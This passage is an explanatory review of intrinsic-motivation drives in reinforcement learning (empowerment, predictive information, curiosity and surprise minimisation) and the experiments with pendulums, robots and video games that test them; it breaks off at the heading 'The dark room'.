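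The bicycle moved at a constant 10 km/h. The rider could lean 2 cm to either side, turn the handlebars either way, or do nothing. The researchers tested 143 starting combinations of tilt and tilting speed, and the bicycle was still upright after 20 seconds for a wide range of them. Many of the failures began in states from which no rider could have recovered. The simulation treated any tilt beyond 12 degrees as a fall, and a fallen bicycle stayed fallen whatever the rider did. Empowerment is zero in such an absorbing state, so the fall rule gave the rider a strong reason to stay upright.

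The third machine was an acrobot, a two-link figure that hangs from a bar and has a motor only at the hips. It swung up from a hang into a handstand and stayed there, but the agent did not work out the fine corrections that balancing requires. It had only three actions: full torque one way, full torque the other way, and a "balance" action. The researchers had designed the balance action with standard control engineering, because full torque in either direction cannot hold a handstand. That action works only very close to the handstand, so the swing-up still came from empowerment.

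Tiomkin and colleagues removed the balancing action. Their double pendulum had links of equal mass and length, and the agent could apply any torque up to 1 newton-metre at the middle joint. The pendulum ended with both links upright. Their agent also swung up and balanced a one-kilogram pole on a ten-kilogram cart, pushing the cart with a force of at most one unit. Their single pendulum was harder to raise than the earlier one because its motor could supply only about a tenth of the torque needed to hold it horizontally.

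In another experiment, Jung and colleagues withheld the equations of motion, so the agent had to learn the pendulum's dynamics as it acted. It retrained its model after every ten observations and got the pendulum nearly upright after about 250. Its behaviour settled within three runs of 500 steps. By comparison, R-MAX, a reinforcement learning method given an explicit penalty for not being upright, took between 23 and 165 runs to settle, depending on how finely the researchers divided up the states. Once settled, R-MAX did somewhat better as measured by that penalty.

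*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) also reports a reliable swing-up, with a neural-network estimate of empowerment and a continuous range of torques.

The difference in speed between empowerment and R-MAX cannot be attributed solely to empowerment. The empowerment agent used a smooth statistical model that could generalise from a few observations to nearby states, whereas R-MAX had to visit its grid of states cell by cell. The empowerment agent also had a second incentive, a form of curiosity that empowerment alone would not have supplied. When its model was unsure what an action would do, the program raised that action's score towards the highest possible empowerment, so the agent tried it.

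### Why upright wins

A small push has a larger effect on an upright pendulum than on a hanging one. Under the equation of motion that Tiomkin and colleagues use, a nudge that sets a one-metre pendulum moving at 1 degree per second shifts it 0.73 degrees in half a second if it starts upright, and 0.32 degrees if it starts hanging. After a full second, the upright pendulum has moved 3.6 degrees, while the hanging one has swung back almost exactly to the bottom. The same effort therefore gives the upright agent a wider range of outcomes to choose from.

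Lyapunov exponents measure how fast small disturbances to a system grow. Tiomkin and colleagues define a version that includes only the disturbances an agent can cause, and show that it belongs to the same family of measures as empowerment. An agent that maximised this measure got the pendulum up about as fast as the kicked version of causal entropic forcing.

In Kappen's analysis the growth of disturbances dropped out of the path entropy, and it can drop out of empowerment too. For a single push and a single measured angle, the capacity is

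C = ½ ln(1 + G²P / (G²N + R))

where G is the factor by which the motion amplifies a push, P is the power of the push, N is the power of the random shoves that act on the pendulum in the same way, and R is the noise in the agent's sensor. With a perfect sensor, R is zero and G² cancels. The upright position amplifies the agent's push, but it amplifies the random shoves equally, and being upright brings no advantage.

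In their preprint, Tiomkin and colleagues call it essential to include sensor noise when comparing states. With noise included, amplification helps because it makes the effect of a push large enough for the sensor to detect. The assumption is reasonable, since real sensors are never perfect. But it means that the preference for upright comes partly from the sensor's precision, which the designer chooses.

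The pendulum results may also be less independent than they look. Control engineers test their methods on upright poles because they are unstable, and empowerment favours instability that the agent can control. Jung and colleagues concede that the drive would fail if the task were to hold the pendulum at a slant, but they argue that a slant is an unnatural goal unless someone asks for it, and that upright is the most unbiased choice. They also note that all their tasks are about staying "alive", unlike mazes, where the goal could be anywhere.

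Tiomkin and colleagues expect that empowerment leads only to a few very specific states, and that increasing it step by step probably won't control anything as complex as a humanoid robot. They suggest combining empowerment with particular goals and a learned model of the world. They also left open what happens when several such agents affect one another. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) have since studied this with two agents joined by a tendon in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*.

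### How far ahead to look

The horizon can change the answer a good deal, even in the empty room:

| Horizon | Cells reachable from the centre | Cells reachable from a corner | Advantage of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 (2.32 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) | 0.74 bits |
| 2 steps | 13 (3.70) | 6 (2.58) | 1.12 |
| 4 steps | 25 (4.64) | 15 (3.91) | 0.74 |
| 8 steps | 25 (4.64) | 25 (4.64) | 0 |

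With eight steps the agent can get from any cell to any other, so all cells score the same and the drive gives no direction. If the horizon is too short, anything beyond it has no effect on the score. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. With a three-step horizon, a waiting passenger raises empowerment only at their location and up to two steps away, because picking someone up adds to what the taxi can do.

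Short horizons are less of a problem for smooth systems such as pendulums, though Jung and colleagues say it is an open question which properties a system needs for this to hold. They chose the horizon, step length and amount of added noise for each system by trial and error. The noise must be large enough that not every outcome counts as distinct, but small enough that the effects of different actions can still be told apart.

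### Planning with your eyes shut

The original definition of empowerment can also mislead in noisy environments, because it measures influence with action sequences fixed in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) demonstrates this in a grid world where noise can reset an agent that strays, and a reset becomes more likely the longer a fixed sequence runs. Measured with fixed sequences, empowerment is therefore highest in a corridor in one corner. If the agent can respond to what happens along the way, empowerment at the centre grows with the square of the plan's length and is higher than in the corridor.

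Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, propose a remedy. Process empowerment replaces fixed sequences with policies that react to each new observation:

E_PR(s₀) = max over reacting policies of I(S_{T+1} ; S₁…S_T, A₀…A_T | s₀)

The main test is a "Windy Bridge", a passage three cells long with water on both sides, leading from a cramped area to a large open one. Gusts push the agent in random directions, and falling into the water is fatal. Under the original measure, empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge because most blind action sequences end in the water, so an agent that moves towards higher empowerment never crosses. Under process empowerment, it rises steadily across the bridge. The two measures are identical without wind, and the gap between them grows as the wind strengthens.

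The researchers also added the drive to ready-made solutions for a hallway with obstacles and a circular racetrack. These solutions had worked only without disturbances. Process empowerment made them much more robust to noise than the original measure did. All these worlds were discrete, and the researchers left continuous ones for later.

The new measure loses some of empowerment's appeal because, as the researchers acknowledge, it gives the agent credit for some things it did not cause. This happens because the formula includes the intermediate states as well as the actions. Suppose a coin lands beside the agent at the first step and stays where it fell. The coin's early state predicts its final state perfectly, so process empowerment goes up by 1 bit, though the agent did not affect how the coin landed. The researchers could have removed this effect by dropping the intermediate states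 from one part of the formula, but they kept them so that a variant of Blahut–Arimoto could solve the problem.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) allows for feedback in another way. It uses directed information, which counts only the information that flows from actions to later observations, so the coin adds nothing. The result is also never lower than with blind action sequences, since a policy that can react to its observations can also ignore them.

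### The controllable toy

A television showing static does not attract an empowerment-driven agent, but one whose channel the agent can change can. Suppose the television in the corner of the empty room has four channels, and the agent can select any of them with one button press, but only from the corner cell. In two steps from the corner, the agent can end up in that cell or either of its neighbours with any of the four channels showing, or in one of three cells farther away with the channel unchanged. That makes 15 outcomes, or 3.91 bits, compared with 3.70 bits at the centre of the room. An agent that starts beside the corner steps into it and stays. With 100 channels, empowerment at the corner is 8.24 bits.

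*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes this kind of trap in general terms. An agent can stay in a small area as long as it has many states to switch between there. The agent really does influence the channel, so noise can't account for the problem. The formula measures how many outcomes the agent can choose among, but not whether any of them matters.

Empowerment may not lead to tool use, because it doesn't distinguish tools from other objects that give the agent more outcomes to choose from. Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it prepares them for more situations. But a remote control raises empowerment in the same way, and an agent maximizing empowerment would prefer whichever object adds more outcomes, which could easily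 be a toy rather than a tool.

The problem gets worse in continuous worlds, where a single knob may have infinitely many positions. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that a state in such a world can have unlimited empowerment and still barely help an agent adapt to a reward it receives later.

One remedy is to restrict the sensed variables. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Empowered Agents* with a simulated four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball, estimating empowerment from learned skills. When the measure covered all 42 variables, including the ant's joint angles and the ball's position, the ant walked to the centre of the arena and stayed there. When it covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and learned to kick and dribble it in different directions.

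The restriction worked without adding a reward for touching the ball. But a person had decided that the ball mattered, and that decision provided much of the information that a reward for playing with it would have.

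## Predictive information in robots that learn to move

Predictive information depends on what a robot's sensors register as it moves, whereas empowerment depends on what an agent could do next, whether or not it does it. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig developed predictive information as a drive in the late 2000s. Simulated robots with this drive have rolled over obstacles and pulled one another along in chains with no reward for either. But the drive doesn't favour balancing, and combining it with a task reward has had mixed results.

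### Varied and predictable

Like any mutual information, the predictive information between past and future sensor readings is a difference between two entropies:

I(past; future) = H(future) − H(future | past)

The first term is large when the readings vary a lot, and the second is small when earlier readings make later ones easy to predict. To raise the difference between them, a robot has to behave in ways that are both varied and predictable, whereas curiosity rewards an agent for bad predictions.

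A robot's whole past and future are too much to compute with, so researchers usually settle for two successive readings:

I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

| Signal | Entropy of the next reading | Entropy once the last reading is known | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fair coin at every step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycle through four states from a random start | 2 | 0 | 2 |
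| Same cycle, but it sticks one step in ten | 2 | 0.47 | 1.53 |

A limp arm has zero predictive information because its signal is constant. A randomly twitching arm also has zero because, like the coin, its past doesn't help predict its future. An arm that circles steadily has positive predictive information, like the cycle.

The random start matters because the next reading has 2 bits of entropy only if all four states are equally likely. Anyone who knew where the cycle began could predict every reading, and both terms would be zero. In practice, researchers often estimate the probabilities by counting readings in a long recording. Each state then comes up a quarter of the time wherever the cycle began, which again gives 2 bits.

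Predictive information doesn't depend on what caused the pattern. A robot with a camera could get 2 bits of it by watching a screen that cycles through four pictures, which would add nothing to the robot's empowerment. The robots in the main experiments couldn't do this because they sensed only their own wheels or joints. A balanced pole scores little better than a motionless one, and a pole spinning at a steady rate would score much better.

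### From homeokinesis to a learning rule

The drive grew out of homeokinesis, which Ralf Der and colleagues proposed in the late 1990s. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (Le Goff, Smith and Hart, 2026) describes it as a balance between two aims. The controller tries to make the sensors respond strongly to the robot's actions while keeping the results predictable. A robot moves chaotically without the second aim and stays still without the first.

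In 2008 Nihat Ay and colleagues derived a learning rule from predictive information, assuming that the world responds to actions in a fixed way apart from Gaussian noise. *Higher coordination with less control* (Zahedi, Ay and Der, 2009) describes this rule as equivalent to homeokinesis.

Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, extended the method to more complicated bodies. At each time step, their robot does the following:

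1. It reads its joint angles s and calculates its motor commands a = tanh(Cs + h). C is a table of connection strengths, h is a set of offsets, and the tanh function keeps each command between −1 and 1.
2. It predicts the next readings with a simple linear model, then adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. It compares the new readings with what the model would have predicted two steps earlier. Part of this gap is the latest error. The rest is the previous error, which the loop through controller, body and world has magnified or shrunk.
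4. It changes C and h in the direction that would magnify such errors more.

Magnifying errors seems an odd way to pursue predictability, but it follows from the formula. If the errors are small and follow a bell curve, predictive information becomes

I = ½ ln |Σ| − ½ ln |D|

where |D| measures the spread of a single step's error and |Σ| measures the spread of the gap that builds up over the window. With one sensor and a two-step window, this simplifies to

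I = ½ ln(1 + L²)

where L is the factor by which the loop multiplies an error in one step. If the loop wipes errors out, L is 0 and so is I. An L of 1 gives 0.35 nats and an L of 2 gives 0.80, so the robot gains by making its own movements less stable. There is a limit to this, because a stronger connection soon pushes the motor command close to −1 or 1. The tanh function is almost flat there, the command stops responding to the sensor, and L falls. A second term in the rule pulls the motor back into its responsive range.

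Martius and colleagues call this version of predictive information "time-local". The ordinary measure depends on how often each reading occurs in the long run, but a robot that keeps changing its behaviour has no stable frequencies. The researchers therefore fix the robot's state at the start of a short window and consider only what could follow within it. In the robot experiments, the window was two steps long.

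The short window has a large effect on behaviour. A motor with strong feedback can have two stable positions. Over a long window, predictive information is highest when the motor spends equal time in both, and the offset h settles at zero. Over a short window, only the present position counts, so the rule destabilises that position until the motor flips to the other, then destabilises the new one. The robot therefore never settles down, which explains much of its liveliness in the experiments.

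The robots weren't strictly maximising I = H(future) − H(future | past), the quantity that motivated their learning rule, because Martius and colleagues took two shortcuts. They left |D| out of the updates, on the grounds that simple controllers produce predictable movements anyway. They also used large, quick updates, which they describe as only a rough approximation to the original quantity. In effect, the rule pushes towards instability, and the predictability comes from the simple controller and the body.

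### Robots in chains

Ay and colleagues tried the drive on a wheeled robot among box-shaped obstacles, and a companion paper by Der, Güttler and Ay studied a chain of five robots. Each wheel had its own artificial neuron, which controlled it and fed its measured speed back into the next command. Predictive information was highest when the feedback was just strong enough to keep a wheel turning in either direction but weak enough for outside pushes to affect it.

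The researchers fixed the chain's feedback at various strengths and calculated predictive information afterwards. They took it as a sign of coordination when the middle robot spread its time widely over the arena, and predictive information was high at the settings where this happened. This is only a correlation, because the chain was not learning to maximise anything.

Zahedi, Ay and Der then let the robots learn. They simulated chains of one, three and five two-wheeled robots in an empty 8 by 8 metre arena, for about 27 simulated hours each. Either each wheel had its own controller or each robot had one controller for both wheels. The controllers sensed only wheel speed, sorted into four bands, and could affect one another only through the pull of the hinges between robots.

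| Final predictive information per controller | One robot | Three robots | Five robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller per wheel (maximum 2 bits) | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| One controller per robot (maximum 4 bits) | 1.66 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The researchers divided the arena into 400 patches and measured how evenly the middle robot visited them. The five-robot chain with a controller for each wheel was the quickest to explore well, followed by the three-robot chain with the same arrangement. The single robot took much longer, though it had the highest predictive information. High predictive information therefore doesn't guarantee wide exploration, and Zahedi and colleagues warn against inferring specific behaviour from it alone.

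According to their analysis, the single robot scored so well because each wheel alternated between two neighbouring speed bands, with a 5% chance of changing direction each time it reached the slower one. The alternation made the readings varied and almost perfectly predictable, but it did little to move the robot around the arena. This easy way to satisfy the drive depends on how the designers divided up the speeds. The researchers argue that the same solutions carry over to finer bands, although the chains coordinated less well with more than eight bands.

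Coordination in the chains also had a simple cause. A wheel at full speed kept its direction about 60% of the time. If one controller switched, the other robots dragged its wheel in the old direction, and its sensor soon registered that direction again. The researchers estimate that the three-robot chain reversed only when about four controllers switched together, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or roughly 3%. Describing the chains' measured exploration as "cooperation" is an interpretation.

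Separate controllers did better than a joint controller, even though the joint controller could have behaved the same way. When the joint controller learned on its own, it got stuck at a worse solution. When the researchers started it from the solution that the separate controllers had learned, it stayed there and kept the high score. So the better result came partly from the designers' choice to split control.

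### An armband and a humanoid

Martius and colleagues tested their rule on an "armband", a flexible ring with 18 joints. A separate neuron controlled each joint and sensed only that joint's position. The motors were too weak to hold the ring in a circle, a shape that would roll at the slightest push.

With fixed connections and no offsets, the ring hardly travelled at any setting. It rolled once the offsets could change fast enough. This result is fairly solid because the researchers measured the distance covered in ten simulated minutes, with ten runs for each update speed. A recorded path also shows the ring climbing over an obstacle and turning back at walls. The ring stopped when the researchers switched the updates off and started again when they switched them on.

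The second body was a humanoid with 17 joints under one controller. The researchers placed it on flat ground, on a bungee cord, on a high bar and in a narrow pit, and ran it for 40 minutes from each of three slightly different poses. The controller started with connections it had learned on the bungee cord. The final connection strengths were grouped by environment, so the surroundings had shaped the controller. A few combined variables described most of the movement over short periods, but more were needed over longer periods. This suggests that the robot passed through a series of coordinated patterns.

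Those measurements show that the humanoid's movements were varied and coordinated, but not that it learned to do anything useful. The evidence for what the movements looked like is mostly video.

### A related rule, and a wheel to turn

*A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence* (Der and Martius, 2015) reports more striking behaviour. Its rule strengthens a connection when a change in a sensor goes together with a later change in the motor command, which the robot infers from its next sensor readings. This makes the controller responsive to outside forces. The rule grew out of work on homeokinesis and predictive information but maximises neither. Der and Martius present it as a way to do without intrinsic motivation, so it is weak evidence for the drive.

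Der and Martius's simulated humanoid fell on its face, swayed, and after a long series of other movements began to crawl forwards. Another sat on a stool with its hands attached to the cranks of a heavy wheel, and eventually turned the wheel steadily. When two robots each held one crank, they synchronized their movements and turned the wheel together. Der and Martius describe these results and show them in videos, but report no success rates. The setup also made turning the wheel fairly likely, because a robot whose hands are fixed to a crank can hardly move its arms without pushing the wheel.

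Der and Martius recorded the foot contacts of a six-legged robot and found several distinct gaits, some familiar from insects. But without help, the robot swayed or jumped on the spot in most runs. It walked after the researchers gave it delayed copies of some sensor readings and set links in its internal model by hand to specify which joints should move in or out of step. They say that the behaviours they report needed no task-specific information, which is hard to reconcile with choosing links to produce walking.

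Le Goff and colleagues used homeokinesis in 2026 to control simulated robots whose bodies were evolving, with 10,000 designs in each run and 20 minutes of movement per design. It could get almost any workable body moving without a long training phase. The best robots visited about half of a flat arena and under a fifth of one with cracks in the floor, though many in the flat arena seemed to drag along the walls or get stuck there. Wheels dominated on the flat floor and legs on the cracked one. Evolution selected many of these bodies by how much of the arena they covered, so a designer's score shaped them even though the intrinsic drive produced their movement.

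### Adding the drive to a task

If predictive information leads a robot to discover useful regularities in its own movement, adding it to a task reward should speed up learning. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) tested this on three simulated tasks in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*. They scored each trial by its task reward plus a small multiple of its predictive information, and also tried plain entropy in place of predictive information.

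The first task was to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it, and agents scored points only while the pole was within 5 degrees of upright. The researchers chose this task partly because the drive works against it. Averaged over 100 runs, predictive information sped up early learning, but agents with the highest weight on it fell behind agents with only the task reward after about 4,000 of 10,000 rounds. Smaller weights gave slight, non-significant gains. Entropy improved learning speed and final performance at every weight.

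In the second task, a six-legged robot with a well-designed controller had to walk as far as it could. It learned quickly without either addition, and neither made any difference.

In the third, harder task, a six-legged robot with a generic controller had to climb out of a walled trap and received no reward until it was outside.

| Height of the walls | Rounds needed, task reward only | Rounds needed, with an added drive at 1% |
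|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 10 cm | 1,100 | 350 |
| 20 cm | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The speed-up was large and grew with the difficulty. But final performance was equal or worse in every case, and entropy worked about as well as predictive information. The researchers argued that early on, a robot without any reward benefits from whatever keeps it trying new movements, but later the added score continues to pull it away from the task. They advised against simply adding the two rewards and suggested reducing the drive's weight over time or combining the rewards differently.

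Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2016) tried multiplying the task score by predictive information. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016) report in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents* that Schossau and colleagues evolved controllers for a simple two-dimensional task under a range of information measures, and that predictive information brought no substantial benefit over the task score alone.

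Montúfar and colleagues got better results with a simulated six-legged robot whose legs had 24 controllable degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. They multiplied forward speed by predictive information, with an adjustable weight on each, and ran 30 robots at each setting. The robots walked fastest with a quarter of the weight on predictive information. With speed alone, some learned to walk well, but more than half made no real progress. They think predictive information helps robots avoid getting stuck at points in learning where every small change makes them slower.

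Multiplying the rewards may not be what made the difference, because adding them gave similar results. The robot and the learning method also differed from those used in 2013. Training stopped after a fixed amount of computation, so the experiment can't rule out that the task reward alone would have caught up with more training.

### Does this count against the drive?

The weaker final performance in 2013 is little evidence for or against the claim that one drive is enough. An agent that maximises the sum of two rewards will give up some task performance for any added reward that favours different behaviour. The claim is about what the drive does alone, or what an agent can learn more easily after following it, but these experiments mixed the two rewards throughout.

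The success of plain entropy is more damaging, because if a drive for variety does as well or better, the part of predictive information that rewards predictability adds little, at least on these tasks. Zahedi and colleagues partly explain this for the cart and pole, whose motion is so regular that there are no further regularities to find. They expected predictive information to help more in the trap, where contact with the walls makes the readings less certain, but it had no clear advantage there either.

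Montúfar and colleagues also came close to testing the drive alone. At one extreme of their reward mixture, forward speed had no weight, and the robots didn't learn to walk fast. By the stated formula, the reward at this setting still turned negative whenever the robot moved backwards, so even with this penalty the drive wasn't enough to produce fast walking. High predictive information often accompanied fast walking, but a robot can evidently achieve it in other ways, as the single wheeled robot did by varying its wheel speed.

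The evidence supports the weaker claim that the drive produces varied and coordinated movement. There is little evidence that this movement will be useful, and the drive works against balancing a pole.

A fairer test of usefulness would let robots move under the drive first, then train them on a task and compare them with robots that had followed entropy alone or had no earlier training. Martius and colleagues suggested something similar, in which a second level of learning could build on the patterns their robots found. Recent research has mostly taken other directions. Shah and Tiomkin list predictive information among the established drives and object that a designer has to choose its variables, but they left it out of their experimental comparison. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) keeps only the predictability half of the drive, giving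 a bonus for actions that a model can easily predict. It adds this bonus to a task reward that keeps the robot from standing still.

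## Seeking surprise and avoiding surprise in games

A robot driven by predictive information has to behave in ways that are both varied and predictable. Other researchers have tested drives closer to just one of these requirements, mostly in video games. Curiosity rewards an agent for observations it predicts badly, while surprise minimisation rewards it for familiar ones. Agents with either drive have learned to play without receiving the game's score, which is odd because the drives are nearly opposites.

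### Curiosity as prediction error

The simplest curious agent predicts its next camera image and gets a reward equal to its error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, pointed out that such an agent could watch leaves in a breeze forever, because it will never predict exactly where each leaf will be. Their agent instead predicts a compressed description of the image, using three neural networks:

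1. An encoder turns each image s into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s), called its features.
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts both the encoder and the inverse model to improve this guess.
3. A forward model takes the present features and the action, and predicts the next features.

The reward is the forward model's squared error, where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale:

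r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The position of a leaf doesn't help to infer whether the agent turned left or right. The features therefore tend to leave it out, and the agent earns no reward from the leaf.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a maze from the shooting game Doom, where the agent got one point for finding a vest about 270 steps away, plus the curiosity reward. When they replaced 40% of each image with white noise, the agent still learned to find the vest every time. An agent that predicted raw pixels managed the task without the noise but did much worse with it.

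Without receiving any points as reward, the curious agent got through just over 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It stopped at a pit that takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross.

An obstacle like this can also undo what a curious agent has learned. The policy trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level with no further training, but only 98 after more training there, still under curiosity alone. The agent couldn't get past a hard stretch, so everything before it became predictable and the reward fell almost to zero. With almost no reward to reinforce it, the policy slowly degenerated, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom.

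### Fifty-four environments without a score

A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran curious agents in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents saw only the screen, and the game score was used only to evaluate them. The researchers also compared several kinds of features, including inverse-model features and the output of an untrained network with random weights.

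Agents with inverse-model features scored higher than random button-pressing in 75% of the Atari games. Agents with random features did so in 70%, which suggests that these games are visually quite simple. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Random play is easy to beat, yet in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. Against the built-in opponent, rallies kept lengthening after the score had levelled off, because the agent was keeping the ball in play and winning points as a side effect.

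In most reinforcement learning, the agent receives a signal when a run ends, and no reward counts after that. Any drive with positive rewards therefore favours staying alive. In Breakout, a game about hitting bricks with a ball, an agent can get a high score from a reward of one point per step survived. Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-run signal so that future reward carried on through death and into the next life.

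The agents still avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen often enough to predict. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of curiosity reward per step on new screens and 0.1 on the familiar opening. A death that makes it replay 50 steps of the opening then reduces its reward by 45 units. In Breakout, a long rally also makes the pattern of bricks increasingly complicated, while losing the last life restores the original wall.

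This explanation assumes that dying returns the agent to somewhere familiar. If dying took it somewhere new, curiosity would favour dying. Burda and colleagues also give some of the credit to game designers, who arrange levels so that a player who makes progress keeps meeting new things. In such games, novelty and score rise together by design.

### Surprise minimisation

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the drive. Their agent starts each run with an empty record. After every step it fits a simple probability distribution to the states it has met so far in that run, and its reward for the next state is that state's log-probability:

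r(sₜ) = log p(sₜ), with p fitted to s₁ … sₜ₋₁

The policy also receives the distribution and the step count as inputs, so the agent can learn to accept some surprise early in a run if that leads to less surprise later.

The Tetris board is 4 cells wide and 10 high, and each piece has three squares. The distribution records how often each of the 40 cells has been full. If every cell has been full a tenth of the time, an empty board earns −6.1 bits, and each full cell lowers the reward by 3.2 bits. Pieces keep falling, so the only way to keep the board nearly empty is to complete rows. After training, the agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on a penalty for losing. Agents trained with two curiosity methods built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse.

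In two scenarios from Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the player. A fireball exploding in the player's face makes an unusual image, and the agent learned to dodge.

Berseth and colleagues also used a simulated two-legged figure. When they started it sliding towards a cliff, it learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. On a narrow pedestal, it learned to stay up while random forces pushed it and boxes hit it. On a treadmill, it learned to jump forward, but it learned to walk well only after the researchers added a curiosity reward. Agents driven only by novelty jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, because falling produces many different positions.

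The researchers intervened more to get these results than the main text suggests. According to the paper's appendix, agents in Doom learned to end each run as soon as possible, since a new run began in a familiar place, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked pieces in one tower to finish the game, so the researchers cleared the board after a loss and let the run continue. The familiar restart that led these agents to end their runs had led Burda and colleagues' curious agents to stay alive. The cliff and pedestal results are more robust, because the figure still fell less often when every run had a fixed length and falling could not end it early.

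### Why opposite drives can both work

A curious agent compares an observation with everything it has ever learned, whereas an agent using this form of surprise minimisation compares it only with the current run, so the two drives are not exact opposites. An agent can combine them. In a haunted-house maze, the surprise-minimising agent did not explore enough to find the one room that its pursuers couldn't enter. With an added bonus for visiting new places during training, it learned to search for the doors and then settle in the safe room.

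The environments explain most of this, though. Berseth and colleagues measured how much the variety of states changed, relative to random play, when an agent sought novelty and when it minimised surprise. They call an environment unstable if the sum of the two changes is negative.

| Game | Change under novelty-seeking | Change under surprise minimisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
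| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, random play produces nearly as much variety as novelty-seeking does because new pieces keep falling, so an agent needs skill to keep the game calm. Berzerk stays fairly calm when an agent does nothing in particular, and seeing something new there requires skill.

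A drive seems to produce competent play when passive behaviour scores badly on it. Curiosity does well in quiet worlds, where nothing new happens unless the agent makes it happen, while surprise minimisation does well in unstable ones, which get messier unless the agent intervenes. This supports the mild claim that a drive without task reward can produce complex behaviour, but it counts against one drive being enough everywhere. Somebody has to choose a drive to suit the environment, and Berseth and colleagues chose their test environments for being unstable. Their measure is little help in making that choice beforehand, since calculating it requires training agents under both drives.

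### The noisy screen

Each drive has a well-known way to fail. A curious agent can watch random static on a television forever, because it never learns to predict the static.

A fair coin illustrates the problem. *Novelty or Surprise?* explains that information theory measures the surprise of an outcome with probability p as −log₂ p, and that the entropy of a random source is its average surprise. An agent that knows the coin is fair gives heads and tails a probability of ½ each, so either outcome has a surprise of −log₂ ½ = 1 bit. Practice cannot lower this, because the agent's model is already perfect.

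Suppose the agent can instead explore a maze where each door leads to a fixed room. At first it treats two rooms as equally likely to be behind a given door. After n visits, a standard rule for learning from counts gives the room it has found there a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2).

| Visit | Surprise from the coin | Surprise from the door | Fall in the door's surprise by the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
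| 1st | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.42 bits |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 10th | 1 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 100th | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A hundred visits to the door yield a total of 6.7 bits, while a hundred coin flips yield 100. Once the agent has learned the whole maze, its reward there falls towards zero, so flipping the coin is more rewarding than visiting any door.

Burda and colleagues tested this problem in one of their 3D mazes by adding a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent got a point for reaching the goal, plus a curiosity reward. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The inverse-model features that had ignored white noise did not prevent the slowdown. They record whatever reveals the agent's action, and a new picture on the screen reveals that the agent just changed the channel.

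One reply is to train several models and reward the agent where they disagree. The models all soon predict ½ for the coin, so their disagreement disappears. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) reports that agents using methods that estimate uncertainty eventually escape the screen, but waste a lot of experience first. The paper describes the problem as still open.

Their own method rewards learning progress, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues had written that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. Hou and colleagues train a second network to predict how large the model's error would have been before its latest update, then subtract the actual error now:

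r = expected error before the update − error after the update

The coin gives no reward on average because its prediction error never falls. The door gives roughly the reward shown in the last column of the table. In tests with added noise, agents using this method explored more of a 3D maze than agents using earlier methods. They also scored higher in Atari games, where they received the game's points as well as the intrinsic reward.

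Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about the right model. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. This lower bound doesn't guarantee that an experience with a higher reward is more informative. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) raises the further problem that a model's error can stay flat or even rise for a while as the model learns. A reward based on falling error would then register no progress, or negative progress.

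### The dark room

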